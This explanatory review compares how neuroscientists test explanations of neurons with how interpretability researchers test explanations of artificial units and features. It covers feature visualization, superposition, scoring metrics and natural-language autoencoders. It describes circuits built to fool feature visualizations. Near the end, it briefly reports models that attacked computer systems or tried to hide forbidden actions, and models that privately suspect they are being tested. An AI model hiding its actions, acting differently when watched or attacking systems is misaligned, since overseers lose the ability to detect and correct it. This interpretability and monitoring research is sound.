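| Movable texture everywhere | 31% |
| Fixed pattern in one part, movable texture in the other | 86% |

The bipartite description therefore accounts for most of the effect, while the simpler texture description fails. The result also shows that a neuron can tolerate variation in one part of an image and still depend on that part more than on the rest. Removing the fixed part of the MEI reduced the response to 74%, while removing the movable part reduced it to 33%.

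Different starting images, training runs, model architectures and synthesis methods produced similar sets of varied images, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. Most neurons in the closed-loop tests had unusually varied sets, but a test on randomly chosen, well-predicted neurons also supported the findings. Photographs alone would seldom have revealed the pattern, because only 0.006% of more than 41 million natural patches had a predicted response at least 85% as large as the response to the MEI.

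Ding and colleagues looked for image changes that keep a neuron's response strong, but this definition of invariance may need to change in higher visual areas. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex (IT) often respond less to an object when its size or position changes, but the order of their responses to different objects stays the same. A search that required a strong response would miss this kind of tolerance.

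### Artificial units with several unrelated triggers

The varied images for a bipartite neuron all share a theme, but many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) calls such neurons polysemantic, the usual term. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons.

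The following invented example has three features and only two neurons. Each row shows the activity when one feature is present at full strength.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect A by multiplying the two neurons' activities by A's pattern and adding the results. The sum is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or C is. If the unit turns negative sums into zero, it responds only to A. Other units can detect B and C in the same way. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the activities are 0.5 and 0.87, and the sums for A and B are only about 0.5 each.

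Neuron 2's activation rises with feature B and falls with feature C, so the input that activates it most reveals its response to B but not to C. In a network with many more features, one neuron's activation may rise with several of them, which makes the neuron polysemantic. This is one reason interpretability researchers now often study feature directions instead of single neurons.

The stimulus that activates a unit most strongly may not be the one that activates it most often. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 for a cat's face and 0.8 for the front of a car. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 10 show a cat's face and 100 others show the front of a car. The ten photographs with the highest activations all show cats, and a search for the input that maximizes activation would probably find a cat or a mixture of cat and car. But 100 of the 110 photographs that activate the unit show cars.

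The project page for *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses a term from interpretability when it describes many visual neurons as "not just" monosemantic feature detectors, meaning detectors of a single kind of thing. A neuron that one feature excites and an unrelated one suppresses resembles neuron 2, but arrangements other than superposition could also produce such a neuron, and the recordings don't establish that superposition is the cause.

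Gondur and colleagues found that suppression lets a population carry more information. They used the outputs of V4 model neurons to recognize objects, then repeated the test with only the part of each output above a threshold. Without the lower part, they needed 2.5 times as many model neurons to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet-50 units, whose negative values they kept for this test, the ratio was 1.6.

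### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

A feature visualization can also be entirely uninformative about how a unit responds to natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks where this happens in *Don't trust your eyes*.

Their first method adds a small circuit to an image classifier. Part of the circuit detects whether an image is natural or comes from a visualization search, which is easy because the search starts from noise and its images look artificial throughout. For natural images, the circuit passes on the signal of the original unit, say a feather detector. For images from a search, it passes on the signal of a different unit, say a donut detector. The search therefore produces a donut, although the circuit's output doesn't respond to donuts in photographs. The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's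 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method works without such a classifier. It adds units that are inactive on natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that visualizations usually reach. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

These constructions prove that a visualization can be completely unrelated to a unit's normal behavior, but not that this happens in ordinary networks. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues took an unaltered Inception-V1 and made visualizations for its output units, whose correct labels they knew. If the visualization for "cat" shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs in the earlier layers too. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class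 score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

The researchers conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. The test supports this conclusion about the route images take through the network, at least in the model they examined. It is weaker evidence that the visualizations misrepresent what finally activates the output unit, because a line drawing of a cat might also activate the early layers differently from photographs and still be a fair picture of a cat.

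Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the best and worst inputs. Two invented units show the idea. Both take a number x between 0 and 1 as input:

- unit 1: f(x) = x²⁰
- unit 2: f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

Units 1 and 2 both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, unit 1 is almost 0 and unit 2 is almost 1. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell the units apart, so any prediction they make for x = 0.5 will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one unit. Their largest possible error is therefore no smaller than if they always guessed an activation of 0.5, the middle of the range.

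The theorem extends this to neural networks in general, including those trained to minimize their errors on data. For any unit, there is another possible unit that has the same best and worst inputs and the same activations on them, but differs so much on other inputs that no prediction method is guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint. A second theorem shows that the extremes aren't even enough to guarantee correctly predicting whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing more about the function can provide a guarantee. For instance, if x is a single number and the activation is known to follow a straight line, the two end points determine every value between them.

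These theorems are about guarantees, so they don't show how often real units behave as badly as the invented ones. They are compatible with Gondur and colleagues' finding that many images from both extremes help to predict typical responses. But they show that an MEI and an LEI together aren't enough to establish what a unit does between those extremes.

Bareeva and colleagues later showed that visualizations can mislead even when the network's architecture is unchanged, and proposed a defence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring what a unit might do, not for confirming it, and advise combining them with natural examples.

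### What a fuller description requires

A description of a unit should cover its whole response range. For the two invented units, one measurement at x = 0.5 would be more informative than any number of searches for the maximum. For a real unit, researchers can include inputs that produce weak, moderate and strong activations, as well as random inputs that show how common each level is. Replacing one narrow sample with another may not help, since Gondur and colleagues found that training only on images near the median response also led to poor predictions.

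The description should also identify inputs that should not activate the unit strongly. The most useful ones are close to the successful inputs but lack the supposed feature. Ding and colleagues used such images as controls for the mouse neurons. The controls were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, but produced much weaker responses. Without them, the responses to the varied images might have shown only that the neurons respond to anything near the MEI.

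Researchers need different searches to find tolerated changes and unrelated triggers. Ding and colleagues started from the MEI and moved away from it while keeping the predicted response high. This works well for exploring variations on the MEI, but it can miss a second trigger if every path to it passes through images that barely activate the unit. Searches from several random starting points have a better chance of finding it. If each search has a 10% chance of ending at the second trigger, ten independent searches have about a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 29 have about a 95% chance. The generator still limits which triggers these searches can reach.

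Showing the unit ordinary photographs of feathers and donuts could have exposed the deceptive circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built. Running the visualization search from more starting points would not have helped, because the circuit responds to every such search in the same misleading way.

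## How explanations of artificial units are tested now

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. Researchers therefore generate explanations with language models and score those explanations automatically. Most of the scoring procedures resemble experiments that neuroscientists have run.

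| Test of an explanation | Closest experiment in neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Generate images or text from the explanation and measure the unit's response | Antonello's team turned explanations of voxels into stories and scanned people reading them |
| Use the explanation to predict activations on existing inputs | Held-out prediction with an encoding model |
| Ask people which of two images activates the unit more | Gondur's team asked people this about V4 model neurons |
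| Edit the explained feature out of an image | Ding's team removed one part of a neuron's MEI |

### Generating images from an explanation

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later studies of image networks use as a benchmark. A text-to-image model turns an explanation of a unit, such as "submarine", into a set of pictures, typically 50. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs of many subjects. If the explanation is good, the unit should respond more strongly to the generated pictures than to the controls.

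CoSy scores the difference in two ways. The AUC (area under the curve) pairs every generated picture with every control photograph and gives the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean activation difference is

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for controls) / standard deviation for controls

Suppose that five control photographs produce activations of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, and three generated pictures produce 3, 5 and 7. The activation of 3 is higher than three of the controls, and the other two are higher than all five. The generated picture therefore has the higher activation in 13 of the 15 pairs, so the AUC is 0.87. The MAD is the difference between the two means, 5 and 2, divided by the controls' standard deviation of 2, which gives 1.5. If the activation of 7 had been 70, the MAD would be 12 but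 the AUC would be the same, because it depends only on which picture in each pair has the higher activation, not on the size of the difference.

Lad's team used nearly the same procedure for neurons in monkey V4, but a digital twin supplied the responses. Testing an artificial unit doesn't require a twin, because researchers can directly measure the activation that the explanation is supposed to predict.

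Kopf and her colleagues first checked the test on output units, whose correct labels are known. In four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three methods of labelling hidden units. For 50 units in a late layer of a ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT's result needs some caution because the method itself picks labels by maximizing an AUC. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into a picture. Its low scores may therefore partly reflect the image generator's limits, much as the images evolved for monkey neurons reflected the limits of the generator used there. Those limits may also explain why, in a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers for all the methods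 tested.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made testing part of the labelling process. They take the 20 photographs that activate a neuron most, group them by appearance and propose labels for each group. A text-to-image model then generates pictures from each label, and the researchers measure the activation rate, roughly the share of these pictures that activate the neuron strongly. For one neuron, the proposed labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" had activation rates of 0.26 and 0.98, so only the second passed the check.

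In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, their labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. But part of this advantage arises because their method also uses the activation rate to discard labels. In the final layer, where the correct labels are known, their labels were hardly closer to the correct ones than CLIP-Dissect's (similarity of 0.791 against 0.787 with the same vocabulary).

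Ji and colleagues say they are following neuroscience, where researchers observe a neuron, form a hypothesis and then verify the neuron's causal role with a controlled experiment. But their experiment changes the image and not the neuron, so it doesn't test the neuron's causal role.

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

Random labels are an easy test because they are usually completely wrong. Researchers are more likely to produce a label that is partly right, such as "animal" or "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined which scores can detect such errors.

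Oikarinen and his colleagues showed that almost all existing tests of a unit's explanation compare two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether, or how strongly, each input contains the concept named in the explanation. The second list may come from human raters, an existing set of labels, another model or the prompts given to an image generator. Tests also differ in their choice of inputs, in whether they score whole inputs or single pixels and words, and in the formula that compares the lists. Oikarinen and his colleagues fitted 19 earlier studies into this framework and compared 18 scores. Like neuroscientists who insist on held-out prediction, they say that an explanation should be tested on inputs that were not used to produce it.

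An invented cat unit shows how much depends on the formula. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 photographs show a cat, and that the unit's activation is 1 for these and 0 for all the others. One of the cats is black, and 100 photographs, including the 10 of cats, show an animal. The scores have these definitions:

- recall: the share of activating photographs that fit the label
- precision: the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the unit
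- accuracy: the share of all photographs on which the label and the unit agree
- activation difference: the mean activation where the label fits, minus the mean elsewhere
- IoU (intersection over union): the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these

| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Activation difference | IoU | Correlation |
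|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| black cat | 0.10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| animal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall, although 90 of the 100 animals don't activate the unit. "Black cat" has perfect precision and an almost perfect activation difference, although it covers only one of the ten cats. Accuracy is above 0.99 for both labels because thousands of photographs neither fit the label nor activate the unit. Only IoU and correlation fall sharply for both wrong labels.

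A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Raters would approve "animal" for the cat unit, since every picture they see shows an animal.

The researchers tested scores systematically by making correct labels worse in two ways. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often selected scores fell by a small but noticeable amount, averaged over several sets of real units in vision and language models.

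| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, calculated as in CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a score had to exceed 90% on both tests, both for these real units and for simulated ideal ones. Five passed: correlation, IoU, the closely related F1 score, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed even though it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

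Most failures occurred because units are rarely active. When simulated units responded to more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall could detect the extra labels. As the units became more selective, the failing scores changed less because inputs on which nothing happens increasingly dominated them. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages features to be rarely active.

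Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing labels test because they hardly change when labels are missing. This makes them practical for generated images, since CoSy counts the generated pictures as examples of the concept and all the control photographs as counterexamples, although some controls may show the concept too. A score that fell whenever labels were missing would penalize the explanation for these mislabeled controls. However, CoSy's scores also can't expose an explanation that is too narrow. For the cat unit, pictures of black cats would all produce an activation of 1, so "black cat" would score as well as "cat". For a polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars, an explanation that mentions only one of them could get a nearly perfect score.

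Oikarinen and colleagues also ranked the scores by how well they picked out the correct label for units with known concepts, such as output units. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outranks every incorrect one and random guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Ponce and his colleagues similarly tested their image search on artificial units with a known best stimulus. Output units are a favorable case, though, because training pushes each one to match a single label. A hidden unit may have no short description that fits it equally well.

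### A search through words

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) combined generated images with a correlation score. Like the evolutionary search used with monkeys, its method needs only the unit's responses and no gradients, but it varies words instead of an image code. A language model receives a list of labels with the unit's average activation for each and proposes a new label. An image generator draws five pictures of it, the network processes them, and the label goes onto the list with its average activation. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a broader label that summarizes the best ones. For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

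The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They calculated CoSy's scores, but because these fail the sanity checks, they then also calculated a correlation across a whole dataset of photographs. A separate model called SigLIP rated how well each photograph matched a neuron's label, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations.

| Labelling method | Average AUC in CoSy | Average correlation across photographs |
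|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE came first on both measures, but the two measures disagree about the other methods. Describe-and-Dissect, which summarizes captions of strongly activating image regions, had the lowest AUC and the second-highest correlation. It even had a higher correlation than LINE in both networks trained to recognize scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that it tends to produce very broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". This could explain the disagreement, because generated pictures of a broad category will include many that leave the neuron inactive. (A software bug also lowered its results in two of the six networks.)

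All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.047 means that a label's match to a photograph accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in the neuron's activation, even though pictures of the label nearly always activate the neuron more than control photographs do. The labels may not be the only cause, because SigLIP's ratings also vary among photographs that have nothing to do with the label. Running the same test on output units with their correct labels would give an estimate of this effect, which could be used much like a noise ceiling for biological neurons. Without that estimate, the correlations are better evidence of which method labels neurons better than of how much of a neuron's behavior its label explains.

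Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked whether LINE benefits from using the same image generator as CoSy. When they gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'. The correlation, which involves no generated images, was about the same with both generators. Part of the AUC therefore depended on using the same generator to help find the label and to test it. An encoding model can similarly share errors with its evaluator.

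In another experiment, the researchers used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. Erasing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activation of the corresponding neurons almost to zero. This shows that each neuron's activation depended on something in the erased area, which pictures generated from the label can't show. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added visible flaws, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong.

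### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Before automatic scores became common, researchers tested whether people could predict what a unit would do. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe experiments by Judy Borowski and colleagues from 2020 and by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues from 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 version, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. The more often participants chose correctly, the more interpretable the researchers considered the unit. In these studies, natural images consistently helped people more than synthesized feature visualizations did.

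Participants don't have to put their explanation into words, so the test also works for visual patterns that are hard to name. But a vague idea may be enough to choose correctly. Someone who thinks that the cat unit detects animals will still choose a cat over a truck, though pairing the cat with a dog would make the question much harder. Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 experiment as roughly an AUC in which the explanation predicts the unit's activity. This score failed their extra labels test because it fell for only 59% of units.

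The experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann's cost $12,000, according to Klindt and colleagues, who replaced the participants with an algorithm. The algorithm compares each of the two new images with the nine strongly activating ones, using a standard measure of how similar images look to people, and chooses the new image with the closest match. Klindt and colleagues also defined an interpretability index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. If these look alike, the unit probably responds to one recognizable thing.

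The algorithm predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well in later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited most of their analysis to an early layer. They grouped images by the pattern of activity each image produced and treated the center of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher on the index than single neurons did, as expected if the network stores features in superposition.

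The researchers then applied the index to three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain and report that the conclusions largely carried over. The index needs only a list of images and responses, so it can be applied to artificial units and biological neurons, and it is one of the few measures that researchers have used on both. With either, it can miss a polysemantic unit's weaker triggers because it considers only the strongest responses.

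Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use strongly activating images in a similar way, to label and search whole networks. For each unit, they crop about 30 of these images to the parts that matter most and pass them to CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The average vector v stands for the unit. The label is the text whose vector t maximizes

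similarity(t, v) − similarity(t₀, v)

where t₀ is the vector of an empty text template. A unit gets no label if even the best match is poor. Researchers can also enter a word and find the units closest to it, for example to look for units that respond to irrelevant features in a network that diagnoses skin cancer. Other measures score how clear, polysemantic or redundant the units are. All of this scales well, but v contains no information about images that leave the unit inactive. A close match therefore shows that the label suits the unit's favorite images, which is again closer to recall than to a full test.

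### Scoring explanations in language models

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation, a test of explanations for units in language models. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, a language model uses the explanation to predict how active the unit will be at each token in a passage of text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The language model and the explanation together act as an encoding model, so simulation is the closest equivalent of the neuroscientists' held-out prediction.

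The choice of passages can undermine the test. Most units are rarely active, so a random sample may contain no activity. Bills and his colleagues therefore took half of their sample from the passages that activated the unit most and half at random, and later studies of sparse autoencoders did the same. With this sampling, correlation no longer passed the extra labels test, because it fell for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% when all the inputs were chosen at random.

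Suppose a unit is active on 2,000 of a million passages, and an explanation fits those 2,000 and 18,000 others. Across all the passages, the correlation between explanation and activity is only 0.31. But if a test uses 25 of the active passages and 25 random ones, there is a 64% chance (0.982²⁵) that the random ones include none of the 1.8% of passages that the explanation gets wrong. The correlation is then a perfect 1, although the explanation fits ten times as many passages as it should. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains a 2023 result from a team led by Jing Huang, in which explanations with very high simulation scores did poorly on a different measure.

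Huang's team had combined two tests. They generated sentences from the explanation to measure precision, and used existing text to measure recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the cat unit, both "animal" and "black cat" would get 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 0.18. Generated text supplies the half of the evidence it is well suited to, and ordinary text supplies the rest. Other researchers have used generated text alone, comparing the unit's average activation on it with that on unrelated text, as Antonello's team later did with stories in the scanner.

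More recent work also uses several tests together. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five new ways of scoring explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) evaluate descriptions of single neurons by detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis. A mode is one of the distinct functions a neuron may have. One of their neurons responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Generating more text about Colorado would not reveal the tornado mode, and a small random sample of ordinary text would probably miss it too.

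### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe the activity of a language model at one moment instead of giving each unit a permanent label. *LatentQA* trains a language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training needs examples with known answers, such as what the model's instructions were, and it's uncertain how well the decoder will answer other kinds of questions.

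Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by using two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activation vector h at a given token into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a good reconstruction ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

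FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The researchers first taught both copies to work with summaries of the text that the model was reading, which produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic, which developed the method, says it uses reconstruction in place of a direct check because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The test is similar to testing an encoding model, since the text must contain enough information to predict the thousands of numbers in the activation. But the reconstructor and the verbalizer are trained together, so they could come to use words in a way that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing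 in the reconstruction goal requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep the texts understandable, they rely on initial training with summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point.

The texts contain false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. When a passage mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might include the false claim that the passage named a particular king. Such a mistake may do little harm to the reconstruction, because the king's name still indicates the right dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighboring tokens. They read the texts with this in mind and look for other evidence before drawing conclusions.

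Some of that evidence comes from changing the model's activity. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". The explanation of its activity at the end of that line, before it had written anything, mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors to steer the model. The steering took effect about half the time, and the rhyme then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit changed the output as expected, so the explanation had captured something the model used. The failures are harder to interpret, because the plan might also be present at other tokens or layers, or the reconstruction might be inaccurate.

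A more independent check came from the training data. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was probably not English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. These examples existed whether or not the explanations were right, so finding them supports the explanations much more strongly than a high reconstruction score does.

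Some claims can't be checked against such a record. For example, the explanations sometimes indicate that the model suspects it is being tested, although it doesn't write this in its answer. To check these explanations, the researchers compared situations where this suspicion should be more or less likely. Explanations mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for conversations with real users, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the explanations were right. However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from the activation that a conversation looks artificial even if the original model had not. In a different kind of test, automated investigators had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly, and those with access to the explanations did better than those without.

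Other tools produce single words or concepts instead of whole sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. They report that the new version finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, but ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

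In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team has also had to investigate cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

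## Which tests carry over from neurons to artificial units

Neuroscientists designed their tests for cells whose responses to the same stimulus vary. They can record these cells only for limited periods and can seldom alter them one at a time. An artificial unit usually gives exactly the same activation to the same input every time, and researchers can read it, overwrite it and test it on millions of inputs. Some of the tests therefore carry over directly, while others need to be redesigned.

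| Test | Does it apply to artificial units? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | As it stands | An explanation can fit its own examples by chance |
| Closed-loop test | With changes | The inputs have to come from the explanation, not from a search on the unit |
| Strong control stimuli | As it stands | A simpler explanation may predict the same activations |
| Off-target effects | With changes | Researchers can measure every unit, so they have to decide which changes matter |
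| Replication across subjects | With changes | A network has no obvious second animal |
| Noise ceiling | Mostly loses its point | Repeating an input adds no noise, though ratings of the input may |

### Full access and cheap testing

When an explanation of brain data fails, neuroscientists can blame signals from an area they didn't record or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that they can't do this when the network is fully observable. But full access doesn't itself provide an explanation. He et al. give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete map of neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behavior.

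Testing an artificial unit takes little compute, so there is little reason to judge an explanation on only 50 inputs. But large samples make statistical significance easy to reach. With a million inputs, a correlation of 0.003 is significant, although it accounts for less than 0.001% of the variance. Researchers therefore need to set a minimum effect size as well as a p-value threshold.

Another problem is that, with many units to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B. If none of those features had anything to do with a given concept, about 3,700 would still correlate with it at p < 0.05. To guard against this, a researcher can require a far smaller p-value, or choose the feature on one set of inputs and test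 it on another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

### Prediction and closed-loop tests

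Held-out prediction carries over to artificial units unchanged in principle, but researchers can easily spoil the test by reusing the same inputs. If they revise an explanation after seeing its results on those inputs, the inputs have helped to form the explanation and are no longer held out. Researchers should keep a final set of inputs that nobody examines until the explanation's wording is final.

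The closed-loop test changes more. The explanation replaces the encoding model, so researchers have to generate the inputs from the explanation, as CoSy does with images.

Researchers can also use an artificial unit's gradients, which aren't available for neurons in animals, to search directly for inputs that activate the unit strongly but don't fit the explanation. Like image synthesis, this search needs a prior, such as a restriction to fluent text, and preferably more than one.

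### Controls and side effects

The simplest rival model in the mouse experiment was a linear receptive field. A natural counterpart for a unit in a language model is a list of words that activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that many autoencoder features activate on only one token or a few. An explanation such as "passages about earthquakes" should therefore have to predict activations better than the presence of the word "earthquake" does.

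Off-target effects are easier to measure in a network than in a brain, because researchers can check every unit. If they present passages about earthquakes and fifty other features respond as strongly as the chosen one, the chosen feature is not *the* earthquake feature. But when they alter a unit directly, almost everything downstream may change slightly. They can compare these changes with those caused by random directions, as used in steering studies.

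### A noise ceiling for the rater

Without noise between repeats, the noise ceiling for an artificial unit is 1. Averaging over repeats is then pointless, and noise in the unit can't explain a low score.

An explanation can still score low because of errors by whoever decides which inputs fit it. Suppose that a unit's activation exactly equals the strength of a concept, and that raters judge this strength with independent errors of the same size. If two raters' judgments correlate at 0.81, either rater's judgments will correlate with the activation at √0.81, or 0.90, which is the highest score a perfect explanation could get. If the raters share a bias, their judgments will correlate more strongly with each other, and this estimate of the maximum score will be too high.

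Results also vary with the choice of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much individual connections in GPT-2 contributed to its answers. Even when they calculated each contribution exactly, it varied from input to input, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. Testing more inputs would reduce the uncertainty this causes, but repeating the same input wouldn't.

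They also repeated the search for a circuit, the subnetwork that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior, on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Overlap was 0.79 with new examples of the same task and 0.80 with rephrased prompts. It also depended on the method's settings. In one model, the circuit from one choice of settings had an overlap of only 0.07 with the median circuit from seven choices.

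Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if overlap under resampling is above 0.8. That threshold is specific to circuits, but researchers could similarly resample the inputs used to score a unit's explanation and report how much the score varies.

### What counts as a second animal

Running a million texts through one network, like recording thousands of neurons in one mouse, can't replace testing a second subject. The choice of second subject depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

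| Claim | What plays the part of the second animal |
|---|---|
| This feature of this model responds to earthquakes | Another kind of text |
| The feature doesn't depend on one particular autoencoder | Another autoencoder trained on the same model |
| Models trained in this way develop such a feature | Another training run from a different random start |
| Language models in general develop such a feature | Models with other designs and training data |

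A company that wants a warning signal for one deployed model may need only the test on other text. Neuroscientists are rarely in this position, because they usually want findings that apply to more than one animal.

When the unit is a learned feature, it is worth testing whether another autoencoder also finds it. Joshi and colleagues note that an autoencoder finds one sparse description of a model's activity, which doesn't show that the description is unique. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting point among autoencoders' known weaknesses. A feature that appears in only one of five autoencoders may still predict its own activations well, but it would be poor evidence that the model treats the concept as a separate unit.

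Features in one autoencoder aren't already paired with features in another, so a researcher has to find each feature's counterpart by comparing activations. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look good partly by chance. As before, the remedy is to choose the match on one set of inputs and confirm it on another.

### The same analysis on a random network

Nobody can give a monkey's brain random connections and repeat an experiment on it. In an artificial network this is easy, and it provides a control that neuroscience lacks. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

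p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them matches it.

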